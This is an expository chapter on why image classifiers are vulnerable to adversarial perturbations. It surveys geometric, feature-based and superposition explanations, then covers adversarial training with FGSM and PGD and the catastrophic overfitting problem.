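Another group of explanations relies on geometry and makes no assumption that the classifier is linear. Take a sphere of radius 1 and mark half of its surface. On an ordinary sphere, a marked hemisphere and the points within 0.1 of it cover about 55% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, they cover more than 94%. The share left out is at most

√(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

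for n dimensions and a distance of ε. A hemisphere is the worst case, so the same limit holds for a marked region of any other shape with at least half the area. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. It comes from the same √n as the noise calculation: each coordinate of a random point is only about 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. Their two classes were spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD from points on a sphere, projecting back onto the same sphere after each step so that the true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack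 found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

They also proved a limit that holds for any model on this data. If a fraction μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Cutting errors ten-thousand-fold therefore only doubles the distance. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and their results fell close to this curve.

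The limit doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and such a classifier exists for this data. A network that squares its inputs reached a perfect solution after enough training. With only a million training points, the same design made no observed errors on random points but still had adversarial examples. Most of its coefficients were wrong, but in ways that averaged out on random points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly even under attack.

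For real images from MNIST, by contrast, an error rate of about 1% doesn't force errors to be nearly as close to the digits as they are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but has an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Something other than the error rate must therefore make trained networks fragile on MNIST.

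### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images with pixels between 0 and 1. Their theorem covers every possible classifier, for any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible images. With a typo corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, it says that the share of the class that is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an error is at least

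1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class's images, on a scale where images spread evenly over all possible pixel values have a density of 1. With U = 1 and ε = 2, fewer than one image in a million is safe. On a photograph with 150,528 values, an ε of 2 is an average change of about 1.3 grey levels.

But images with U = 1 look like television static, and natural images occupy a tiny part of the space. If each pixel in a class of 784-pixel images used only half of its range, U would be 2⁷⁸⁴, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 13, or 0.47 per pixel. The guarantee is also weak for L∞ budgets, which most attacks use, because ε then stays below 1 however many pixels there are. Attacks can still succeed where the theorem guarantees nothing.

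Shafahi and colleagues increased the number of pixels in MNIST digits without changing their content by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became more fragile on the larger digits. The researchers proved that the best possible classifier would not become more fragile relative to image size, so they attribute the networks' added fragility to training. They also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of pixel values. The photographs were much easier to attack, probably because they are more varied and so have a lower U. The researchers call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the images, the norm and the attacker's strength.

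Later measurements on real data also suggest that geometry is not a complete explanation. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of images and concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are fragile. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took three sets of images and shrank each to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. As the resolution rose, each class filled an exponentially smaller part of the space, and U grew so fast that the theorem's lower limit was below zero and therefore uninformative.

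Yet attacks did get easier on larger photographs. The researchers trained 192 networks and picked the most robust one for each dataset and image size. For food photographs, the typical change needed to make that network misclassify 90% of the images it had got right fell from about 4.5 grey levels per value at 64 × 64 to 1.9 at 400 × 400. The fall was larger on the other two datasets. Extra pixels had made no difference with the enlarged digits, and the results may differ because larger photographs contain real extra detail. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

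### Networks with random weights

A network that has not been trained cannot have overfitted, so it provides a way to check whether the architecture alone is enough to cause fragility. Bubeck and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, random weights of variance 1/d, and inputs with d values and an L2 norm of √d. The sign of the output gives the class. They proved three facts that hold with high probability:

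- The output is about 1 in size.
- The gradient has an L2 norm of about 1.
- The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d.

A step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore changes the sign. Since the input has length √d, the perturbation is smaller than the image by a factor of about √d. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' second premise, at least for random networks. For ReLU networks, a single fixed direction changes the sign for nearly all inputs.

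Convolutional networks are harder to analyse than fully connected networks because they reuse the same weights across the image. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed the limits on width for fully connected networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) then proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but the proof did not give a way to find them, and the perturbations were larger than necessary.

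In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed both gaps. They proved that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step of constant L2 length changes the class. If most pixel values are not close to zero, this length is of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the total number of input values. That is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of this size. The theorem has several conditions:

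- The weights are random, drawn from the usual starting distribution.
- The network has two classes and a fixed number of layers.
- The number of channels (values per image position) does not grow too much from one layer to the next.
- The non-linear step is smooth, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.
- The image is large enough, and no input value exceeds 1 in size.

For a photograph with 150,528 values, 1/√d is 0.26%. DeepFool's perturbations on GoogLeNet, a trained network, averaged 0.19% of the image's norm. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because the theorem omits a constant factor that depends on the architecture.

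The theorem shows that a convolutional network can be fragile before it has seen any data, so overfitting is not a necessary cause. It does not show that fragility persists after training, which changes the weights and can move images away from the boundary. The 2025 paper cites proofs that some trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples, but these proofs do not cover the deep networks that people use. Bubeck and colleagues point out that training can also remove the near-linearity, since networks trained on attacked images can resist one-step attacks.

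### Human vision as a counterexample

A theorem about every classifier also applies to a person's labels. If the geometric guarantees held for natural images under small perturbations, people would have adversarial examples too. Yet people correctly read the attacked photographs, and even MNIST digits with changes of 0.25 per pixel. Some labelling therefore withstands these perturbations, so high dimension alone can't explain why networks fail.

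This comparison is not quite fair, because attackers compute perturbations from a network's gradients but cannot compute such gradients for a person. Tanay and Griffin suggest challenging anyone who worries about adversarial examples for humans to generate some.

In principle, a neural network could resist small perturbations as well as people do. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with one large enough hidden layer can represent any function, including one that stays constant around each training image. But ordinary training only rewards correct labels on the training images, so the network doesn't have to learn such a function. Linearity explains how small weights can add up to a wrong answer, but not why training gives so much weight to patterns that people ignore.

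## Why classifiers are fragile: the features they learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice, which predict the label on new images but which a small perturbation can reverse. Training may favour these patterns because they help the network classify images correctly. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as the cat's ears do, training for accuracy doesn't favour the ears over the texture. On this view, an attack succeeds by changing evidence that is normally reliable.

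### Useful patterns that an attack can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this stays true when an attacker picks the worst perturbation δ within the budget for every image:

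average of [lowest y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out what this means for a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of the pixels. For an L2 budget of ε, weights a, and a weighted sum with standard deviation s across the dataset:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖₂ / s

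Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.3 and weights of L2 norm 1, and the attack has a budget of 0.5. If a feature's weighted sum has a standard deviation of 5, the attack reduces its usefulness by 0.1, to 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the attack reduces its usefulness by 1, to −0.7, so the feature now points to the wrong class. The fragile features are therefore those along which images vary little. The same directions make Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries fragile.

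### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations matched the labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Run 100 steps of PGD towards the target, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, this is about 2.3 grey levels per pixel value.
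4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test it on clean test images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set is a collection of cats labelled "deer" and dogs labelled "frog". Yet the new networks classified many clean images correctly:

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
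|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts photographs into nine broad groups, and its perturbation budget was 3. CIFAR-10 is the better test because 118 of Restricted ImageNet's 203 original classes are dogs. Unless the researchers balanced the groups, a classifier could score about 58% by always answering "dog".

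The result with fixed targets is more surprising, although the accuracy is lower. All the training images labelled "deer" look like cats, so a network that learned from their visible content would label clean cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. The new network gave the true label for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content.

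As a control, the researchers computed the perturbations on a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images are attacked anew at each step. Such a network should rely less on fragile patterns, so its perturbations should contain fewer of them. The new network then gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

To study transfer, Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. Attacks computed on the original network more often fooled the designs that were more accurate on clean images. This fits the idea that perturbations transfer because separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns.

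### Removing the fragile patterns

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they altered a different, randomly chosen image over 1,000 gradient steps, until the two images produced nearly the same values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the training image's label, then used ordinary training on the resulting "robust" dataset. For comparison, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network.

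| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, "robust" dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, comparison dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

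The attacks used PGD on CIFAR-10 test images. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps or switching to the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered the accuracy of the network trained on the "robust" dataset by at most two percentage points.

Changing only the training images therefore made an ordinary network much harder to attack. This is evidence against any claim that a particular design or training method makes networks fragile regardless of the data. Changing the images does not replace adversarial training, because the researchers needed an adversarially trained network to build the dataset, and that network was still far more robust than the one trained on the dataset.

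### The published replies

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with responses from the researchers. Several of the comments offered other explanations for the relabelling result.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the experiment can work without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then relabelled the 50,000 training images with this network's answers and kept only the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new network trained on those unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace sees both results as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. A network's mistakes contain information about how it classifies, so they can teach a second network to classify in a similar way.

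The MIT researchers replied that this kind of distillation passes on features, as they had hypothesized. If the first network's fragile features didn't help classify clean images, a second network that learned them would also do badly on those images.

Another possibility is that the attack adds faint traces of robust features. With random targets, the visible content has no correlation with the new labels, so even a weak trace of the target class is informative. Goh (2019) measured this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a new linear classifier on only ten features from a robust linear classifier. After training on the random-target images, it classified 23.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. After training on the fixed-target images, it got 6.81%, which gives no sign of leakage. The original 63.3% result with random targets therefore overstates what non-robust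 features can do alone, and the 43.7% result with fixed targets is more reliable.

In his other comment, Goh found a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. The MIT researchers agreed, but replied that such mixtures could not produce the fixed-target result, because an attack would flip only the useless part and the useful part would still tie the image to its original class. Nobody in the exchange had a definition that separates these mixtures from features that are themselves both useful and fragile.

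### Adversarial examples without useful features

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that teach a new network almost nothing. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while using ten others, trained separately, to keep the perturbation from working more widely. With f for the network under attack and f₁ to f₁₀ for the others, the attack minimises:

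loss(f, x + δ, target class) + average of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, true class)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong label. The second keeps the other ten networks on the right one, which discourages any change that really resembles the target class. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets:

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a newly trained network | After relabelling: true label | After relabelling: shifted label |
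|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled f about as often as PGD did, but it rarely transferred, and networks trained on its images learned the visible content rather than the perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. The first row also qualifies the original finding, because with an L∞ budget, even when the images came from ordinary PGD, the new network predicted from the visible content more often than from the perturbations.

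Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

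In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that adversarial examples can be bugs and say they never meant to rule this out. They claim that removing bugs such as overfitting will not be enough, because networks would still learn patterns that are useful but fragile. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because his perturbations did not transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them, which fits the trend across the five network designs.

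More recent work suggests that a network can do well while relying heavily on fragile patterns. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training so that it rewarded non-robust features in face-recognition networks. They wanted to protect privacy, because someone with a network's weights can often reconstruct recognisable faces from its training data. With their method, the share of reconstructions that another network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the protected networks were more accurate than those using rival defences. They were also easier to fool with small perturbations.

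### Superposition

Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility mainly to the data. Another explanation is based on how a network stores what it has learned. In this research, a feature is a property of the input, such as "has wheels", which the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with n values has n dimensions, so it has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed with very small networks that a layer can represent more than n features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

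The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, then reading off feature j gives:

aⱼ + sum over the other features of aᵢ · (vᵢ·vⱼ)

The sum would be zero if all the directions were at right angles. If five features instead share two dimensions, with their directions spaced 72° apart, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. An attacker who raises a feature's two neighbours by 0.1 each and lowers the other two by 0.1 each increases that feature's reading by 2 × 0.031 + 2 × 0.081, or about 0.22, without changing the feature itself. Raising the feature itself by 0.1 would add only 0.1.

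Interference does little harm on ordinary images if most features are absent from each image, because a non-linear step can remove small errors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half the variance of each. An attacker can defeat this protection by slightly activating many features in a combination that natural images never contain.

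In the toy networks studied in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The researchers were hesitant to say how much it contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Testing superposition with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in which they could control the overlap. Each input contains some numerical evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network has to pass this information through a bottleneck, a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the researchers knew the rule that determines the correct class, they could check that each perturbation left that class unchanged.

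They derived the L2 perturbation that most increases the lead of a target class t over the original class s. With W for the weights leading into the bottleneck, and w_s and w_t for the weights that compute the two scores, it is:

δ proportional to Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The researchers compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of 0.

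This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the target's lead, which gives the best L2 step whether or not the features overlap. Removing the bottleneck was a more telling test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class.

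The experiment also provides an explanation of transfer. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together, then trained networks from different random starts. Networks arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less, so stronger correlations in the data leave fewer possible layouts:

| Correlations in the data | Layouts in separately trained networks | Attacks that transferred |
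|---|---|---|
| None | Vary widely | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | Partly alike | 33% |
| Across all classes | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

The researchers then tested image classifiers, adding a bottleneck just before the final scores. An attack that makes a classifier label a truck as a car also changes the scores for other classes, for instance by raising "ship" and lowering "horse". On CIFAR-10, the overlap between the classes' weights predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since two dimensions leave few ways to change ten scores independently. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded, so interference between the final class directions can't be the whole explanation.

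A network can also develop a bottleneck without anyone adding one. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, cut the number of dimensions a CIFAR-10 classifier effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is "sufficient (though not necessary)" for adversarial vulnerability.

### Does robust training reduce superposition?

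If superposition makes networks fragile, training them to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks trained on rarer features packed in more of them and were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training.

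For evidence from a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of active features, and treated a larger reconstruction error as a sign of more superposition. The error was lower for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than less superposition, but adversarial training changes a great deal about a network, and they had no way to alter superposition in ResNet-18 and see whether its robustness changed.

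Elimadi (August 2026) proposed in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that the two explanations are linked because adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. He used the same kind of toy network but made 70 of the 100 features fragile in advance by multiplying them by 0.2, and multiplied the other 30 by 6. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped those 70 features and no others. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network kept all 100.

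The experiment's design made this outcome likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of the input, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could have. An attacker could therefore create or erase any weak feature, so the network gained little by storing them. Elimadi also limited the main comparison to sparsity levels at which adversarial training had a clear effect. The study shows that the proposed mechanism can operate, but whether it operates in image classifiers is untested.

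### Are people swayed by the same perturbations?

Experiments can test the claim that people don't notice these patterns. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations on several networks at once, with an L∞ budget of 32 grey levels out of 255. They showed each picture for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds, covered it with noise, and asked people to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes than when the same perturbation was upside down, so the noise the perturbation adds does not by itself explain the mistakes.

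In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 grey levels. They showed people two versions of the same picture, perturbed towards different classes, and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat, even when the picture showed nothing like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even at 2 grey levels.

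This slight bias in a forced choice is much weaker than the confident errors that networks make. But a perturbation that only exploited a flaw in one network's weights should not affect people at all. The bias suggests that people can also weakly perceive some of the patterns that networks use.

### Where the explanations agree and where they compete

Some observations don't distinguish between these accounts because all of the accounts predict them. Adversarial examples may transfer between two networks because the networks have similar gradients, learned the same fragile patterns, or arranged their features in the same way. Similarly, adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy because the network gives up useful patterns or because it has to store fewer features to avoid interference.

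The accounts differ on what would happen if researchers changed only the data or only the network. If fragile patterns in the images are the cause, removing them should help even when the network's design stays the same, and training on the "robust" dataset did raise accuracy under attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. If superposition is the cause, giving the network more room to represent the same data should help. It did in the artificial task, but that task contains no hidden patterns that predict the label, so the result can't rule out that such patterns matter in photographs.

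The two groups also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it depends on the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. A direct test would have to follow one feature through several networks that store it differently. This is difficult in image classifiers because researchers don't have a reliable list of the features these networks learn.

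Neither account covers networks with random weights, which have not learned any features. The linear and geometric explanations are still the only ones available for those networks.

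## Training on attacked images

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked images to help it resist attacks. It remains one of the most reliable defences, but it slows training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Some versions also produce networks that resist only the attack used in training.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the original images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst image within the budget around each original:

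choose θ to minimise the average, over all training images, of [the highest loss(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ within the budget]

The attacker's maximisation now sits inside the trainer's minimisation. If the highest loss is low enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can change its label. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack stands in for it:

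1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Attack each image, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step to lower that loss.
5. Go back to step 1 with the next batch.

The attack has to run again after each update because the weights have changed and old perturbations may no longer work. Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds its exact maximum. A ReLU network's loss is not smooth and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

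For logistic regression, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The worst perturbation lowers the true class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so for an image of class 1 with score s, training minimises:

log(1 + e^(−(s − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|))))

In the four-pixel example from the section on FGSM, this replaces the score of 0.44 with 0.44 − 0.65 = −0.21, if we ignore clipping. Each weight now subtracts ε times its size from the score. With equal numbers of images in each class, a weight increases the average worst-case lead of the correct class only if the pixel's average value differs between the classes by more than 2ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares this subtraction to an ordinary penalty on large weights, but notes that its effect can fade once the model classifies the images confidently.

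The formula also suggests why clean accuracy might suffer. A network that ignores pixels whose averages differ between classes by less than 2ε loses the information those pixels carry about the class.

### Training with one-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for step 2 and trained on a mixture of clean and attacked digits. Their maxout network's error on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left that error between 86% and 90%. Error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

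The 17.9% came from the same one-step attack that the researchers had used in training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tried stronger attacks. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet in batches of 32 images, half of them attacked with one step towards the least likely class. They drew a new budget at random for each attacked image because a fixed budget gave resistance only at that value. At a budget of 8 grey levels, the network's accuracy under this one-step attack was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. The training gave almost no protection against repeated small steps towards the least likely class, under which accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network.

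### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found something odder when they both trained and tested with FGSM. The network did better on attacked photographs than on clean ones:

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | 2 grey levels | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

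FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable perturbation. The researchers believe that the network learned to infer the label from this pattern, an effect they called label leaking. It disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label, and also with iterated attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. The MNIST network from 2014 had leaked labels too, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test digits, so nobody had noticed.

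For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the label that the model predicts, but this works badly in training. Under FGSM at 8 grey levels, a network trained that way had an accuracy of 40.9%, barely above the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training. For training, they recommend using a random or least likely target class instead.

Hiding the true label may not always be enough. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that didn't use the true label. After one-step training, the gradients before and after the attack were slightly negatively correlated at some small budgets, so a full step along the original gradient could lower the loss. If this explanation is right, training has changed the shape of the loss so that FGSM overshoots. Whatever the cause, if accuracy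 is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, the attack isn't working.

### Training with PGD

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD from a random start, using 40 steps per image on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. They didn't use restarts, because each pass through the training data starts the attack from a new random point.

On MNIST, the PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. FGSM cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The PGD-trained networks are the robust networks from the section on many-step attacks. Under the strongest PGD attacks, their accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10.

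Transfer attacks did less damage, but the amount depended on the network used to compute the perturbations. PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary network left the robust CIFAR-10 network at 86.0%, close to its clean accuracy, while those computed on a second PGD-trained network lowered it to 64.2%. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply when the attack's L∞ budget went slightly above 0.3, the budget used in training.

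Network size mattered more than in ordinary training. The decision boundary has to avoid the whole box of allowed images around each training image instead of a single point, which takes a more complicated function. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks with PGD, the networks gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. This may explain why Kurakin and colleagues, who suspected that their models were too small, had gained nothing from training on iterated attacks a year earlier.

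The main drawback is the extra computation. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass per update. FGSM training needs two, one for the pixels and one for the weights, and PGD training with K steps needs K + 1, which is 8 for the CIFAR-10 network and 41 for the MNIST one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, ran Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware, and training took 4,966 minutes, or almost three and a half days.

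### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training would save most of that time if it protected against PGD. Wong and colleagues tested several versions on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They measured attacked accuracy with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts, and used the same time-saving techniques for every method in this table:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
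| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The two zeros come from a sudden failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network resists PGD reasonably well at first, but within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data) its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images. Its accuracy under FGSM stays high.

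They explain that FGSM, when it starts from the original image, never moves a pixel by only part of ε. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, the network trains on 0.47 and 0.53 but never on 0.485 or 0.515. It can learn to have a low loss at the two extremes and a high loss in between. FGSM then always skips the high-loss region, while PGD's smaller steps can land in it. The researchers checked this by running PGD on both kinds of network. Most of the perturbed pixels ended up near the edge of the budget on a robust network, while more of them ended up in between on a collapsed one.

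A random start lets training include pixel changes smaller than ε. The trainer first moves each pixel by a random amount between −ε and +ε, then takes one FGSM step and clips the result to the budget. A step of 2ε removes this benefit because it pushes every pixel with a nonzero derivative to the edge of the budget, wherever it started. This is why the network trained with a step of 16/255 collapsed.

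Wong and colleagues also recommend a quick check at the end of each epoch. The trainer runs five steps of PGD on one batch of training images and stops training if accuracy has suddenly dropped. Based on older results from other networks, they conclude that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but their table doesn't quite support this. With the same time-saving techniques, PGD training was 4.6 points better and took under six times as long.

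### Recent work on the collapse

A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack both with and without a random start. Clean accuracy was 69.20% and 74.61%, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the collapse. Replacing the sign step with a step for a finite p-norm avoided the collapse and gave 58.43% accuracy on clean images and 25.89% on attacked ones.

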